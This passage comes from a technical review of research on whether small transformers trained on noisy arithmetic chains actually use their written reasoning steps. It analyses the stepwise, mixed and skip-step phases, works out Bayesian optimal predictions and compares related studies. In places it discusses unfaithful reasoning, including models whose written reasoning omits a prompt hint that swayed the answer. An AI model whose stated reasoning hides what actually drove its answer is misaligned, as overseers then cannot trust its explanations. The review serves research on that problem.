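| 1% | 10% | 90% | 99% | skip-step |
| 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% | mixed |
| 10% | 1% | 99% | 90% | stepwise |

When one source is clearly better, the network learns to use it, but when the two are equally good, training ends in the mixed mode. Wang and colleagues give two explanations for the mixed mode that are hard to reconcile. Their main text says that combining question and step gives the smallest loss. In an appendix, they compare the network's output with the theoretically best prediction and find that it does not reach it within 62,500 training steps, although the outputs in the other two runs do. They suggest that the mixed mode is a local minimum or a saddle point, a region where small changes to the weights bring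 little or no improvement although a better solution exists elsewhere. If the second explanation is right, the network is stuck, and its uniform output is weak evidence of how a fully trained network would handle two equally reliable sources.

To test how much noise faithful reasoning can withstand, Wang and colleagues trained networks on a grid of noise levels, with ε₁ from 0.01 to 0.5 and ε₂ from 0 to 0.7. For each ε₁, changing the step usually changes the answer until ε₂ reaches a critical value, so the interventional non-flip rate (INR) is low. Above that value, INR rises sharply and the answer hardly depends on the step. When 1% of the questions are faulty (ε₁ = 0.01), the critical ε₂ is below 0.1, since the main run ended in the skip-step mode.

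INR stays low even when the steps contain slightly more errors than the questions, which means the networks still use the step. The threshold therefore lies past the point where the two sources are equally good. When the questions are very noisy, skipping the step improves accuracy little or not at all, and the networks use the step more often.

However, a low INR doesn't distinguish the stepwise mode from the mixed one, and the run with 10% noise in both places ended in the mixed mode. The threshold therefore separates networks in which the step has some influence from those in which it has almost none. A network just below the threshold may be following the step, or comparing it with the question and spreading its probability across answers when the two disagree.

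The threshold also depends on when training stops. Wang and colleagues fixed the noise in the questions (ε₁) at 0.1, varied the noise in the steps (ε₂) from 0.001 to 0.9, and labelled the network's mode at many points during training. As the noise in the steps increased, the networks went through more of the phases, and when it was high, longer training moved them gradually towards skip-step reasoning. (In one place the paper attributes the shift to noise in the question, but this experiment varied only the noise in the steps.) They conclude that prolonged training on reasoning examples may make a model less faithful. Their results support that warning only for data in which the steps are less reliable than the questions. With 10% of the questions and 1% of the steps faulty, the network settled in the stepwise mode and its output converged on the best possible prediction, so there is no reason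 to expect further training to change its mode.

### Why the networks use the step first

If the training data contain no errors, the question and the step always lead to the same answer, so all three rules give a loss of 0 and the data don't favour any of them. Yet the network that Wang and colleagues trained on clean data was stepwise, with an INR of 0.

They explain this by simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find a simple function before a complicated one when both fit the data about equally well. Going from 18−19 to 96 takes one operation, while going from 2×9−19 to 96 takes two. The network has to learn the multiplication in any case to write the 18, but that token requires only the product. To skip the step, the network has to multiply and then subtract within three layers while computing a single token.

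This also explains the order of the phases. In the main run, the network first learns the easy rule and reaches 90%. It moves to the harder rule only when the loss can't fall further without it.

Wang and colleagues tested the explanation in two ways. In one test, they made the question harder while leaving the step as easy as before. The new questions had the form (a+b)×c−d, and the step carried out the first two of the three operations at once, leaving only the subtraction. If simplicity matters, the network should now keep using the step under more noise. As predicted, with ε₁ at 0.01, the sharp change to skip-step reasoning came at a higher ε₂ than with two-operation questions, and the measures of unfaithfulness were lower.

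The small transformer could solve the harder question in one go, since it switched to skip-step reasoning once the steps became noisy enough. The difficulty delayed the switch but didn't prevent it. A more serious complication is that Wang and colleagues also reduced the modulus from 97 to 29 for the harder task. A smaller modulus changes how hard every operation is to learn, so the comparison isolates the number of operations only if the two-operation networks had the same modulus.

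Experiments with larger models suggest the same, although the noise is more severe. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained half-billion-parameter models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30×30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a written record of a standard search algorithm (A*) exploring it, and the path. In one version of the data, they swapped the records between mazes, so each record was unrelated to its maze but the path was still correct. As with ε₂ = 1 in the arithmetic task, the written steps carry no information about the answer, and the model has to find the path from the maze itself. Models trained on the swapped records did about as well as models trained on the correct ones, and better on mazes of a kind absent from their training data.

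A transformer can learn to skip a long chain of reasoning if the chain is useless, but how well it then performs seems to depend on how much it has to skip. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) applies the same swap to grade-school mathematics problems, where the number of operations sets the difficulty. The model trained on swapped steps kept much of the benefit of writing steps, but as the number of operations grew, its accuracy dropped sharply compared with models trained on correct steps. The harder-question test would predict this, because each added operation makes it harder to go directly from question to answer and makes usable written steps more helpful.

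The other test by Wang and colleagues dealt with position. In the normal order, the step stands right next to the answer, so a network might use it simply because it is the most recent expression. They therefore swapped the two expressions in otherwise identical, error-free training data:

18−19 → 2×9−19 → 96

After the swap, changing the short expression still changed the answer every time, as it had before. If position were decisive, the network should have computed the answer from the longer expression instead. It used the simpler expression in both positions, which is good evidence against the explanation from position, at least for data without noise.

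A second result from the same test is weaker than it looks. The two inconsistency ratios, which count right answers that follow a wrong middle expression, rose after the swap, RIR₁ from 0 to 1.00 and RIR₂ from 0 to 0.99. (Wang and colleagues describe a fall in their text, but their table shows a rise.) They explain that using the short expression now counts as skipping a step, since it comes first and the long one lies between it and the answer, which is true by definition. But the rise may also come from how the ratios identify a wrong expression. A network that reads 18−19 and has to replace the 18 with a product has 96 correct choices, including 1×18, 2×9 and 3×6. If it picks one at random, it matches the product in the original chain about once in 96 times. If the ratio counts every other choice as wrong, RIR₂ would be 0.99 even for a network that makes no mistakes.

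### The shortcut experiment

People who test large models often find that a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a famous professor favours option C, pulls the answer towards C while the written reasoning never mentions the hint. Wang and colleagues looked for a counterpart in arithmetic. They trained networks on chains of the form

(a±b)×c → d×c → e

with a modulus of 38 instead of 97. Because 38 is not prime, some values of c reveal a good deal about the answer before anyone has worked out d. Wang and colleagues selected test questions in which c is 0, 2 or 19 and compared the network's behaviour on them with its behaviour on all questions, with 1% of the questions and 10% of the steps faulty.

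INR was higher on the shortcut questions and became high early in training. Wang and colleagues write at one point that it was lower, but their figure caption and other measures fit only a higher value. RIR₁ was also higher, and the output changed less when they altered the step. Runs at modulus 94 with more noise in the steps showed the same pattern. They conclude that shortcuts encourage a network to bypass its written reasoning.

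The arithmetic of the task undermines that conclusion. If c is 0, then d×0 is 0 for every d, so a purely stepwise network will correctly give the same answer whatever number replaces d. If c is 19, the answer depends only on whether d is even or odd, so a random replacement leaves it unchanged half the time. If c is 2, about one replacement in 19 leaves the answer unchanged. A purely stepwise network would therefore have an INR of about 0.52 on the shortcut questions and about 0.08 on all questions. The other two measures also shift, because a wrong d often leads to the right answer when c is 0 or 19.

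A gap between the two sets of questions would appear even if no network took a shortcut. To show that networks rely on the shortcut, an experimenter would have to show that the gap is larger than it would be without shortcuts, or choose replacements that must change the answer. With c at 19, for example, the experimenter could replace every even d with an odd one. A stepwise network would then always change its answer, while a network that bypassed the step never would. The addition and subtraction in the main experiment do not have this problem, because every change to d changes the value of the step.

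The three shortcut values also differ greatly in how much they narrow the answer. A c of 0 determines it. A c of 19 leaves two possibilities, 0 and 19. A c of 2 only rules out the odd numbers, and the answer is 0 in just one case out of 19. Separate results for each value would be more informative than the average over all three.

### Seeds, sizes and later studies

The main results held under several small changes to the task. With a modulus of 83, or with brackets around the multiplication, INR dropped to about 0 and then rose towards 1, entropy again rose temporarily, and the network again ended in the skip-step mode. At modulus 83, accuracy rose from 90% to about 99%, as in the main run.

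The timing of the phases depends much more on chance than their order does. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment that maps modes against noise and training time with three datasets, generated in the same way from different random seeds. The general tendency was the same, but the phases began at different times, and for some noise levels the final mode also differed. A statement such as "at this noise level the network becomes skip-step after so many training steps" therefore describes only one run.

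The size of the network also matters. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of layers from three to five and changed nothing else, the rise in entropy disappeared and the curve only went down. INR still fell sharply, returning to 1 between 5,000 and 10,000 training steps, so the reasoning step did briefly influence the answer. When they then raised the modulus to 113, still with five layers, the rise in entropy came back, along with the sequence of stepwise, mixed and skip-step reasoning.

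Wang and colleagues regard the result at modulus 113 as evidence that the phases occur in networks of more than one size. The two runs are consistent with that view, but also with the more modest one that the mixed phase lasts long enough to notice only when the task is hard for the network. A larger network may pass through the phase too quickly to measure, or may not enter it at all. Two runs at five layers, with considerable variation between seeds, are not enough to distinguish these possibilities.

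Wang and colleagues did not test any large language models, and they trained their own models only by next-token prediction. Many current models are also trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards correct final answers, and this might change how much the answer depends on the written steps. When Valmeekam and colleagues applied such training in their maze experiments, more solutions became correct, but the written steps did not become valid more often, and in some cases they became valid less often. Validity is not quite the same as faithfulness, because a model can write an invalid step and then follow it. Still, the result gives no reason to expect that rewarding correct answers would fix the written reasoning.

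*Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2026), the closest later study of how faithfulness changes over training, found a similar decline under quite different conditions. It studied latent reasoning, in which a model carries out intermediate steps in its internal states without writing them down. In the main task, ProsQA, a model reads a description of a network of one-way links and must say which of two targets can be reached from a starting point. Jin, Yang and Wang changed one link so that the other target became correct, and counted how often a model that had been right before the change switched to the new answer.

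One of the training methods, COCONUT, starts with written steps and replaces them one after another with internal states. Over two stages of this training, the accuracy of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) rose from 72.8% to 90.6%, while the share of correct switches fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. The share fell at the same point with two other random seeds, and a model about ten times as large also became less responsive as its accuracy rose. When Jin and colleagues postponed the stage at which the share fell, it fell later too.

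As in the arithmetic experiment, accuracy improved while the model relied less on the reasoning it was supposed to use, and testing only the finished model would have missed the change. But the behaviour is different. Jin and colleagues changed the question, and a skip-step network of the kind Wang and colleagues describe would respond correctly to that change because it uses only the question. A model that keeps its old answer after the facts have changed must be using some incomplete cue in the question. The cause also differs, since COCONUT deliberately removes the written steps during training, while the arithmetic data stay the same. The result supports testing models throughout training, but it does not replicate the phases.

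*The Kinetics of Reasoning* (Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite order in 12-layer transformers trained from scratch on error-free reasoning about invented facts, such as who is the tallest of several people. Early in training, the models often gave a correct answer after skipping or contradicting the steps. The steps and answers agreed only later. In the arithmetic experiment, the networks follow the step early on and abandon it later, if at all.

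Two differences may reconcile the results. First, the data of Pengmei and colleagues contained no noise, so the steps their models learned from were always reliable. Wang and colleagues also found that networks trained on clean data end up stepwise, so the two studies disagree only about the beginning of training. Second, a wrong step in a comparison doesn't always produce a wrong answer. If the true heights are 65, 72 and 68 and the model writes 60 for the first, the second person is still the tallest, and a model that follows its own steps will give the right name. Such harmless errors, which cannot occur in the arithmetic task, could explain some of the early mismatch between steps and answers.

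Pengmei and colleagues also found a task on which skipping steps did not work. The models had to look up a chain of facts, for instance from a person to an employer, from the employer to a city and from the city to a country. On people who had not appeared in any training question of this type, models trained to answer directly got 0% right, and models trained to write the intermediate facts got 100%. If noise had made those written facts unreliable, a network of that size would have had no other method that worked.

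## What the best possible prediction looks like when two sources disagree

In the noisy arithmetic task, a known program creates every error, so we can calculate the probabilities that a perfect predictor would output when the question and the step disagree. We can then compare these with the mixed mode, in which the network's output is close to uniform. The formulas, percentages and losses for this task are calculated from the noise rules that Wang and colleagues describe and are not findings of their paper.

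### A weighted split

Take the altered chain 2×9−19 → 40−19 at the noise levels of the main run, where 1% of the questions and 10% of the steps contain an error. The question implies 96, the step implies 21, and the correct answer is the one from the original chain. The disagreement can have arisen in three ways:

- The question is sound and the step is faulty. This has a probability of 0.99 × 0.1, or 0.099, and the answer is 96.
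- The question is faulty and the step is sound. This has a probability of 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.009, and the answer is 21.
- Both are faulty. This has a probability of 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.001, and the answer can be any number.

The ratio is 99 to 9 to 1, so a perfect predictor puts about 91% on 96, 8% on 21 and 1% on everything else. This follows from Bayes' rule, which weights each explanation by its prior probability and by how often it would produce the observed input. The specific numbers in the chain don't matter. A random replacement is equally likely to be any of the 97 values, so a 40 in the step is no more suspicious than a 41.

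The exact weights include a small correction, because a random replacement sometimes equals the original number. With N for the modulus, they are:

- question's answer: (1 − ε₁ + ε₁/N) ε₂
- step's answer: ε₁ (1 − ε₂ + ε₂/N)
- all other answers together: ε₁ε₂ (N − 2)/N

Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights, ε₁ + ε₂ − ε₁ε₂, gives the probabilities. The formulas assume that an error in the question changes one of the two factors, here 2 and 9, and that neither factor is 0. If a factor were 0, some errors in the other factor would not change the product, so the question would be more reliable than usual.

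The first three rows below are the runs that Wang and colleagues tracked in detail. The last is the noisiest combination on their grid.

| Errors in questions (ε₁) | Errors in steps (ε₂) | Question's answer | Step's answer | Other 95 answers together | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 90.8% | 8.3% | 0.9% | 0.38 |
| 10% | 10% | 47.4% | 47.4% | 5.2% | 1.10 |
| 10% | 1% | 8.3% | 90.8% | 0.9% | 0.38 |
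| 50% | 70% | 41.6% | 18.1% | 40.3% | 2.88 |

None of these is close to the uniform distribution, which has an entropy of 4.57. Even in the last row, the question's answer is almost a hundred times as likely as any single number outside the two candidates. The ideal output becomes uniform only if both the question and the step are pure noise. So a network that spreads probability evenly when the question and the step conflict is discarding evidence that a perfect predictor would use.

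### Checking without correcting

In the blog post *emergent reasoning*, Zhong (2026), one of the paper's authors, attributes the rise in entropy to the network's need to resolve the inconsistency between question and step, and sees it as a sign of the self-verification that large models show when they review their own reasoning. The calculation supports only part of this reading. A perfect predictor resolves the inconsistency by favouring the more reliable source, which an even spread of probability does not do. But one would expect an almost even spread from a network that can detect a disagreement and cannot yet work out the question's answer.

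Detecting the disagreement may well be easier than outputting 96. To predict the step, the network has to compute the product, 18. If the context then contains 40, the network can find the disagreement by comparing the two numbers. To output 96, it would also have to carry the unwritten 18 forward and subtract 19 from it.

A verification-only predictor is an idealised version of such a network. It is given the written step and whether that step agrees with the question, but it cannot compute the question's own answer. At the noise levels of the main run, a step that disagrees with the question is still right 8% of the time. The predictor should therefore put 8% on 21 and spread the other 92% evenly over the remaining 96 numbers, about 0.96% each. This output is only 0.10 nats from the uniform distribution. Wang and colleagues report that the divergence from uniform falls to about 0 in the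 mixed phase, which fits a verification-only network nearly as well as an exactly uniform one.

When the question and the step each have 10% noise, a step that disagrees with the question is right 47% of the time, so a verification-only predictor gives it a probability of 47%. That output is 1.48 nats from uniform, which makes the two easy to tell apart.

### What each rule costs

The next table gives the mean loss at the answer token over all chains, including those in which question and step agree. Each rule outputs the best probabilities that its information allows, except for the second, which by definition spreads its probability evenly over all 97 numbers whenever there is a conflict. (The rough figures of 0.78 and 0.50 given earlier for the first two rules ignored replacements that happen to equal the original number.)

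| Rule | ε₁ = 1%, ε₂ = 10% | ε₁ = 10%, ε₂ = 10% | ε₁ = 10%, ε₂ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| Uniform under conflict | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Verification-only | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Skip-step | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Full Bayes | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.04 |

In the main run, a network that detects a conflict lowers its loss by only 0.01 if it keeps 8% of the probability on the step's answer instead of spreading it all evenly. Training therefore does little to correct an output that is slightly too even.

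At equal noise, an exactly uniform response has a higher loss (0.86) than stepwise reasoning (0.77). Wang and colleagues' first explanation for the mixed mode at equal noise is that combining both expressions gives the smallest loss. This is true of the full Bayesian combination, which has a loss of 0.21, but not of the uniform rule. If the network had moved from a well-calibrated stepwise rule to exact uniformity, its loss at the answer would have gone up.

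A verification-only network would have improved from 0.77 to 0.58. Its most probable answer is always the step's, so it would be right in 90% of chains, the same as a stepwise network. A network that is exactly uniform under conflict would be right in about 81%. In the main run, the accuracies of the verification-only and uniform networks differ by only about one percentage point.

Accuracy can't show how much a network gains from using both sources well. When the two sources are equally noisy, the full Bayesian predictor is right in 90% of chains, no more often than a network that uses only the question or only the step. When the sources conflict, its best guess is right 47% of the time, whichever candidate it picks. But the Bayesian predictor gives better probabilities, because it is almost certain when the sources agree and splits its probability almost evenly between the two candidates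 when they conflict. This lowers the loss from 0.77 to 0.21.

### The run that missed the optimum

The loss table also gives a scale for interpreting the KL divergence between the network's output and the best prediction, which never reached 0 in the run with equal noise. *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) states that the expected loss of any predictor equals the loss of the Bayesian predictor plus the average KL divergence from the Bayesian prediction to the predictor's own. At equal noise, this divergence is 0.57 for a stepwise network, 0.65 for one that predicts uniformly under conflict and 0.38 for a verification-only network. If the divergence is measured in this direction, on chains with the same noise as the training data, the value at which it levels off would help identify what the network is doing.

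The same arithmetic means the label "skip-step" needs qualifying in the main run. A pure skip-step network has an average gap of 0.06, which is small because most chains contain no conflict. On the conflicting chains alone, the gap is 0.47. A network that had reached the optimum would still keep 8% of its probability on the step's answer in those chains, and its output would shift when someone changed the step. The non-flip rate would not reveal this dependence on the step, because the network's most probable answer would always be the question's answer.

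At equal noise, the network may get stuck partly because it has no easy way to improve on verification alone. In the main run, it can follow the question on every chain, which lowers the loss from 0.48 to 0.10. At equal noise, doing this would raise the loss from 0.58 to 0.77. To improve, the network has to compute both answers and divide its probability between them, but only when they conflict. A lack of incentive is a poor explanation, since going from verification-only to full Bayes would save 0.38 nats per answer, compared with 0.44 in the main run. The lack of an easy improvement is compatible with Wang and colleagues' suggestion of a local minimum or saddle point, but the loss table alone can't confirm either explanation.

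### Rising entropy and falling loss

A calibrated predictor's mean entropy cannot rise while its mean loss falls on the same data, but this happens in the arithmetic networks as they enter the mixed phase. Several features of the experiment could explain this.

Wang and colleagues compute the entropy on chains in which the network writes its own step, but they compute the loss on the training data. About 11% of the training chains in the main run contain a conflict. A network that spread its probability evenly in every conflict would exceed 0.77, the average entropy of a calibrated stepwise network, only if more than 17% of the chains it wrote contained conflicts. This could happen while the network still multiplies unreliably. Once it multiplies well, the share of chains with conflicts depends on how the experimenters pick the step. Sampling from accurate probabilities would produce conflicts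 in about 11% of the chains, and always taking the most probable step would produce almost none.

The two curves also cover different tokens, since the entropy refers only to the answer and the training loss includes the step as well. A network that guesses evenly among the 97 numbers has a loss of 4.57 on the first number of the step, where the best possible loss is 0.83. Learning to multiply can therefore lower the loss on that token by up to 3.7 nats. Switching from stepwise reasoning to a uniform prediction when the sources conflict lowers the loss on the answer by only 0.28 nats, so the total loss could fall even if the loss on the answer rose for a while.

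Finally, the network may be overconfident in the stepwise phase. Suppose it gives the step's answer a probability of 99.9% on every chain, although the step is right only 90% of the time. Its entropy is then 0.01 and its loss at the answer is 1.14. If it moves to uniformity under conflict, its entropy rises to 0.49 and its loss falls to 0.49. The network is now better calibrated, and its entropy has risen as much because it is no longer overconfident as because of any new uncertainty about inconsistent reasoning.

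More than one of these three explanations may be correct. To tell them apart, an experimenter could compute loss and entropy at the answer alone, on one set of held-out chains with the same noise as the training data. If loss and entropy still moved in opposite directions, miscalibration would be the only one of the three left.

Language models also show a gap between their entropy on text they generate and their loss on other text. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) describes this gap for a recurrent network and for GPT-2. The entropy of each new word rose as the generated text grew longer, whereas it would have stayed constant for a perfectly calibrated model.

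Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, repeated the comparison with four families of models, the largest with about 70 billion parameters. They gave each model 128 tokens of a Wikipedia article, a story or a solution to a programming problem, let it continue for up to 1,024 tokens, and averaged the entropy over 5,000 continuations. As the text grew longer, the models' loss per token on the original human continuations stayed level or fell slightly. The entropy per token on the models' own continuations was much higher than that loss, and the gap grew with length.

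Cao and colleagues attribute the gap to accumulating errors. A model occasionally produces a token that was rare in its training data, and once that token is part of the input, the model's later predictions become less certain. For articles and stories, the gap was nearly as large in larger models as in smaller ones, while for code it shrank moderately with size. Training models to follow instructions lowered the entropy but raised the loss, and the largest of these models ended up with too little entropy.

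This is an imperfect precedent for the explanation from self-written chains. The drift in large models builds up over hundreds of tokens, but the arithmetic network writes only one number that it could easily get wrong before the answer, so the effect could be large only if that number were often wrong.

### Small transformers that come close to the ideal

Small transformers do not typically fall short of the optimum as they do here at equal noise. In the symbol-matching task of Agarwal and colleagues, described earlier, the entropy of the network's output differed from the ideal by an average of 0.003 bits in the main experiment and 0.007 bits in a comparison of several architectures. But the evidence in that task never conflicts, because each revealed pair rules out one candidate and no pair supports a candidate that another has ruled out.

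Two of their other tasks are closer to a conflict. In the first, a hidden process moves among five states and emits symbols that are unreliable signs of the current state, so one symbol may suggest one state and the next another. The network's entropy error was 0.000075 bits over 20 observations, the length used in training, and 0.029 bits over 50. In their comparison of architectures, a transformer of almost the same size had an error of 0.049 bits, which suggests the exact error depends heavily on the details of the network and its training.

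In the second task, the network receives six noisy measurements of a linear relationship with three unknown coefficients and has to predict a seventh. Because of the noise, usually no choice of coefficients fits all six exactly. The network's output was 0.034 nats from the ideal, compared with 0.22 for a network of similar size without attention. So transformers can learn to weigh imperfect evidence with enough practice in training. However, the evidence in these tasks consists of many similar observations, whereas the arithmetic chain has just two sources, one of which is much harder to evaluate than the other.

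Feder and Urbanke give an example in which the difficulty of the computation matters. They trained transformers on sequences of 16 symbols, each standing for a pair of values. The two values in a pair follow separate random processes, and the assignment of symbols to pairs changes from one sequence to the next. To predict well, a network must infer which symbols belong together. They compared the networks with a Bayesian predictor that is given the rules for generating sequences but not the particular processes or assignment. They measured the extra loss relative to a predictor that is also given the processes and assignment.

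| Predictor | Extra loss after 1,024 tokens (bits) |
|---|---|
| Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs | 0.124 |
| Two-layer transformers (two runs) | 0.143 and 0.134 |
| Eight-layer transformers with more training (two runs) | 0.040 and 0.040 |
| Bayesian predictor that uses the pairs | 0.038 |

The two-layer networks came close to the best prediction possible without the pairs. Under the verification-only account, an arithmetic network that can't perform the full computation similarly settles near the best prediction available from part of the information. The account is also consistent with the five-layer arithmetic network, in which the temporary rise in entropy disappeared. Feder and Urbanke changed the size of the networks and the amount of training together, so their comparison doesn't show which made the difference.

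### When the training assumptions are wrong

The accuracy of a Bayesian prediction depends on its starting assumptions. In the main run, it is correct to put 91% on the question's answer because the questions are far more reliable than the steps. If the noise levels were reversed after training, with errors in 10% of the questions and 1% of the steps, a network that had learned the old optimum would still put 91% on the question's answer in every conflict. That answer would be right only 8% of the time. The network's entropy on those chains would still be 0.38, but its loss would be 2.36.

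Feder and Urbanke tested whether transformers behave this way. They used 64 symbols, each standing for a pair of values as before, but with a fixed assignment that a network could learn in training. They then shuffled the symbols for the test. If a predictor still decodes them with the old assignment, the two resulting processes are no longer independent. More text cannot help the predictor, because no pair of independent processes fits the data.

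The transformer matched the Bayesian predictor as closely when that predictor failed as when it succeeded. For one set of sources, Feder and Urbanke calculated in advance that the Bayesian predictor's extra loss would settle at 2.237 bits per token. After 1,024 tokens, the extra loss was 2.299 bits for the Bayesian predictor and 2.309 for the transformer. For an easier set of sources, the losses were 1.039 and 1.040, respectively.

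In another test, the beginning of a sequence conflicted with the rest. Feder and Urbanke replaced one or both of the underlying processes after 256 tokens without marking the change. A Bayesian predictor that assumes a stable source keeps combining the old evidence with the new, so it recovers slowly. The transformer's extra loss followed this predictor's curve through the jump and the recovery. Replacing both processes should add twice as much loss as replacing one. After 1,024 tokens, the expected increase for both was 0.345 bits and the measured increase was 0.350. The match between the curves is stronger evidence than the doubling, which is weak by itself because any predictor that treats the two processes separately and alike would show it.

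These networks had at most 26 million parameters and were trained only on synthetic data. Feder and Urbanke also note that a matching loss doesn't prove that a network computes Bayesian probabilities internally. They expect the match to fail where the training data do not come from a stable family of sources, because there is then no well-defined Bayesian predictor to compare the network with. A large language model's training text contains many kinds of error at rates that vary by document type, so nobody can calculate an ideal split for it as one can for the arithmetic task.

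### Moving from one predictor to another

A network that ends up near the Bayesian prediction may use other strategies first. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal account of these changes. In one of its tasks, a program fills a fixed number of urns with balls of several types in random proportions. Each training sequence is drawn from one of these urns, and the network must predict the next ball.

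Two Bayesian predictors are possible. The memorising predictor assumes that the balls come from one of the training urns and works out which one. The generalising predictor assumes that they could come from any urn the program might have filled, and estimates the proportions from the draws so far. The memorising predictor usually has the lower loss on the training data, but it is more complex because it has to store every training urn.

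Wurgaft and colleagues model the network's output as a weighted average of the two predictions. The weights depend on the log odds of the memorising predictor against the generalising one:

log odds = γ n^(1−α) ΔL − ΔC

Here n is the amount of training, ΔL is the memorising predictor's advantage in loss, and ΔC is the additional penalty for its complexity. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. Early in training, n is small and the penalty outweighs the advantage in loss, so the network generalises. As n grows, the advantage can outweigh the penalty, and the network switches to memorising. With more urns, the penalty is larger and the switch happens later.

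Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only three constants: α, γ, and an exponent in the complexity penalty. Their model predicted the outputs of transformers throughout training on three kinds of task, including at combinations of training time and number of tasks not used for fitting. On average, it accounted for 97% of the variation in linear regression and agreed with the network on 92% of classifications. For the urns, the rank correlation between its predictions and the network's outputs was 0.97. The fit is impressive for so few constants, but it covers only sequences of the kind seen in training, and compressed file size is a crude measure of how hard something is for a transformer to learn.

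This trade-off between loss and complexity resembles the simplicity bias that, according to Wang and colleagues, leads their networks to use the step first. Wurgaft and colleagues also found that wider networks penalised complexity less and switched sooner. This may be related to why the five-layer arithmetic network moved quickly to skip-step reasoning, although that network was deeper, not wider.

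However, a weighted average of stepwise and skip-step predictions cannot explain the mixed phase. An equal mix of the two would put 45% on the step's answer and 50% on the question's, which is about 3.5 nats from uniform, but Wang and colleagues measured a divergence of about 0. At least one other predictor must therefore be involved, and Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they have worked out their account for only two. The verification-only predictor is a natural candidate, since its loss lies between the other two and it requires the network to detect an error without correcting it. If the network passes through a verification-only stage, the probability of 21 on the altered chain should drop to about 8% before the probability of 96 begins to rise.

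## Whether large models drift toward uniform predictions

When the question and the step conflict, a small arithmetic network can go through a phase in which it spreads its probability almost evenly over 97 numbers. A large language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, most of which are never plausible answers. We need to know which outcomes the even spread would cover before we ask whether a large model does the same.

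### Uniform over what

| Even spread over | Outcomes | Probability of each | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens | 50,000 | 0.002% | 10.82 |
| The numbers in the arithmetic task | 97 | 1.03% | 4.57 |
| The options of a multiple-choice question | 4 | 25% | 1.39 |
| Two rival answers | 2 | 50% | 0.69 |

A model that gives each of four options 25% is as uncertain as the question allows, but its entropy is more than 9 nats below the maximum for the vocabulary. An even split between two rival answers is different, because it rules out every other answer. On a yes-or-no question, this split looks the same as complete uncertainty about the options.

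These distinctions hardly matter in the arithmetic task. Its vocabulary has only four tokens besides the 97 numbers, so an even spread over all the tokens has an entropy of 4.62, against 4.57 for the numbers alone. The marginal distribution (how often each answer occurs overall) is also almost uniform, because all answers are equally likely and their counts in two million chains typically differ from the average by less than 1%. A network with a nearly even output could therefore be treating all answers alike or reproducing their frequencies in the training data. Wang and colleagues' measurements can't separate the two, but an experiment that made a few answers much more common than the rest could.

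In natural language, the marginal distribution of tokens is far from uniform. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common word occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. If a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens followed this law, the most common token would have a probability of 8.8%, and the entropy of the marginal distribution would be 7.56 nats, 3.3 below that of the uniform distribution. Even a model that ignored its input would therefore have a lower loss if it predicted these frequencies than if it gave every token the same probability.

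### Falling back on the best constant guess

A general hypothesis about neural networks predicts a drift of this kind. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's output approaches the optimal constant solution, which is the single output that would give the lowest average training loss if the output could not depend on the input. For a classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, this is the marginal distribution of the training labels.

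The researchers trained image classifiers and other networks on eight datasets and tested them on altered data, such as noisy photographs or sketches of the same objects. To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, they trained a second, simple network to distinguish it from the training data. The more easily the second network could do this, the closer the first network's outputs came to the constant guess. The trend held for three loss functions and several architectures, but the only text model was DistilBERT, a small model that classifies text and does not generate it.

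Kang and colleagues attribute this to biases, the fixed numbers that each layer adds after multiplying its input by weights. An unfamiliar input tends to match the learned weights poorly, so the products shrink from layer to layer and the biases increasingly determine the output. They calculated the output that the biases produce when a late layer receives no signal, and it was close to the best constant guess.

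The hypothesis applies only to inputs with many dimensions, and it assumes that the relation between inputs and correct labels stays the same. It fails for some inputs, including adversarial ones, which someone has altered to fool the network. Kang and colleagues say they can't yet specify when the fallback occurs or how far it goes.

The hypothesis is about unfamiliar inputs, but a conflict can be familiar. About 11% of the training chains in the main arithmetic run contain one, so the networks had trained on many conflicts before their outputs became nearly uniform. For a large model, "The capital of Poland is London" is an unusual sentence, but its words and pattern are familiar, so it may be too ordinary to trigger this mechanism.

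A network's fallback prediction also depends on its training. Kang and colleagues trained one network to predict rewards of 1 for naming the right class out of ten, −4 for naming a wrong class and 0 for abstaining. The best constant guess is then −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so the network abstained more often as the images became noisier. An ordinary classifier cannot abstain, so it kept naming classes. For a network that predicts the next token, the best constant guess is the overall frequency of each token.

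### Neurons that regulate confidence

When some language models are uncertain, their predictions move towards the token frequencies of their training text. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared the outputs of Pythia 410M, a model with 410 million parameters, with the token frequencies in its training text. Outputs with higher entropy tended to be closer to those frequencies.

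Stolfo and colleagues traced part of this effect to single neurons, the units inside a layer. They held one neuron at its average value and measured how the output changed, then repeated the test while preventing any change along the direction that separates common tokens from rare ones. If the change in output mostly disappeared, the neuron worked by moving the output towards or away from the token frequencies. They found these token frequency neurons in Pythia 410M, Pythia 1B and GPT-2 Small.

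One of these neurons works in an unexpected way. When it is more active, it moves the output closer to the token frequencies by lowering the scores of common tokens and raising those of rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model on average gives common tokens even more probability than their frequency warrants, which the neuron corrects.

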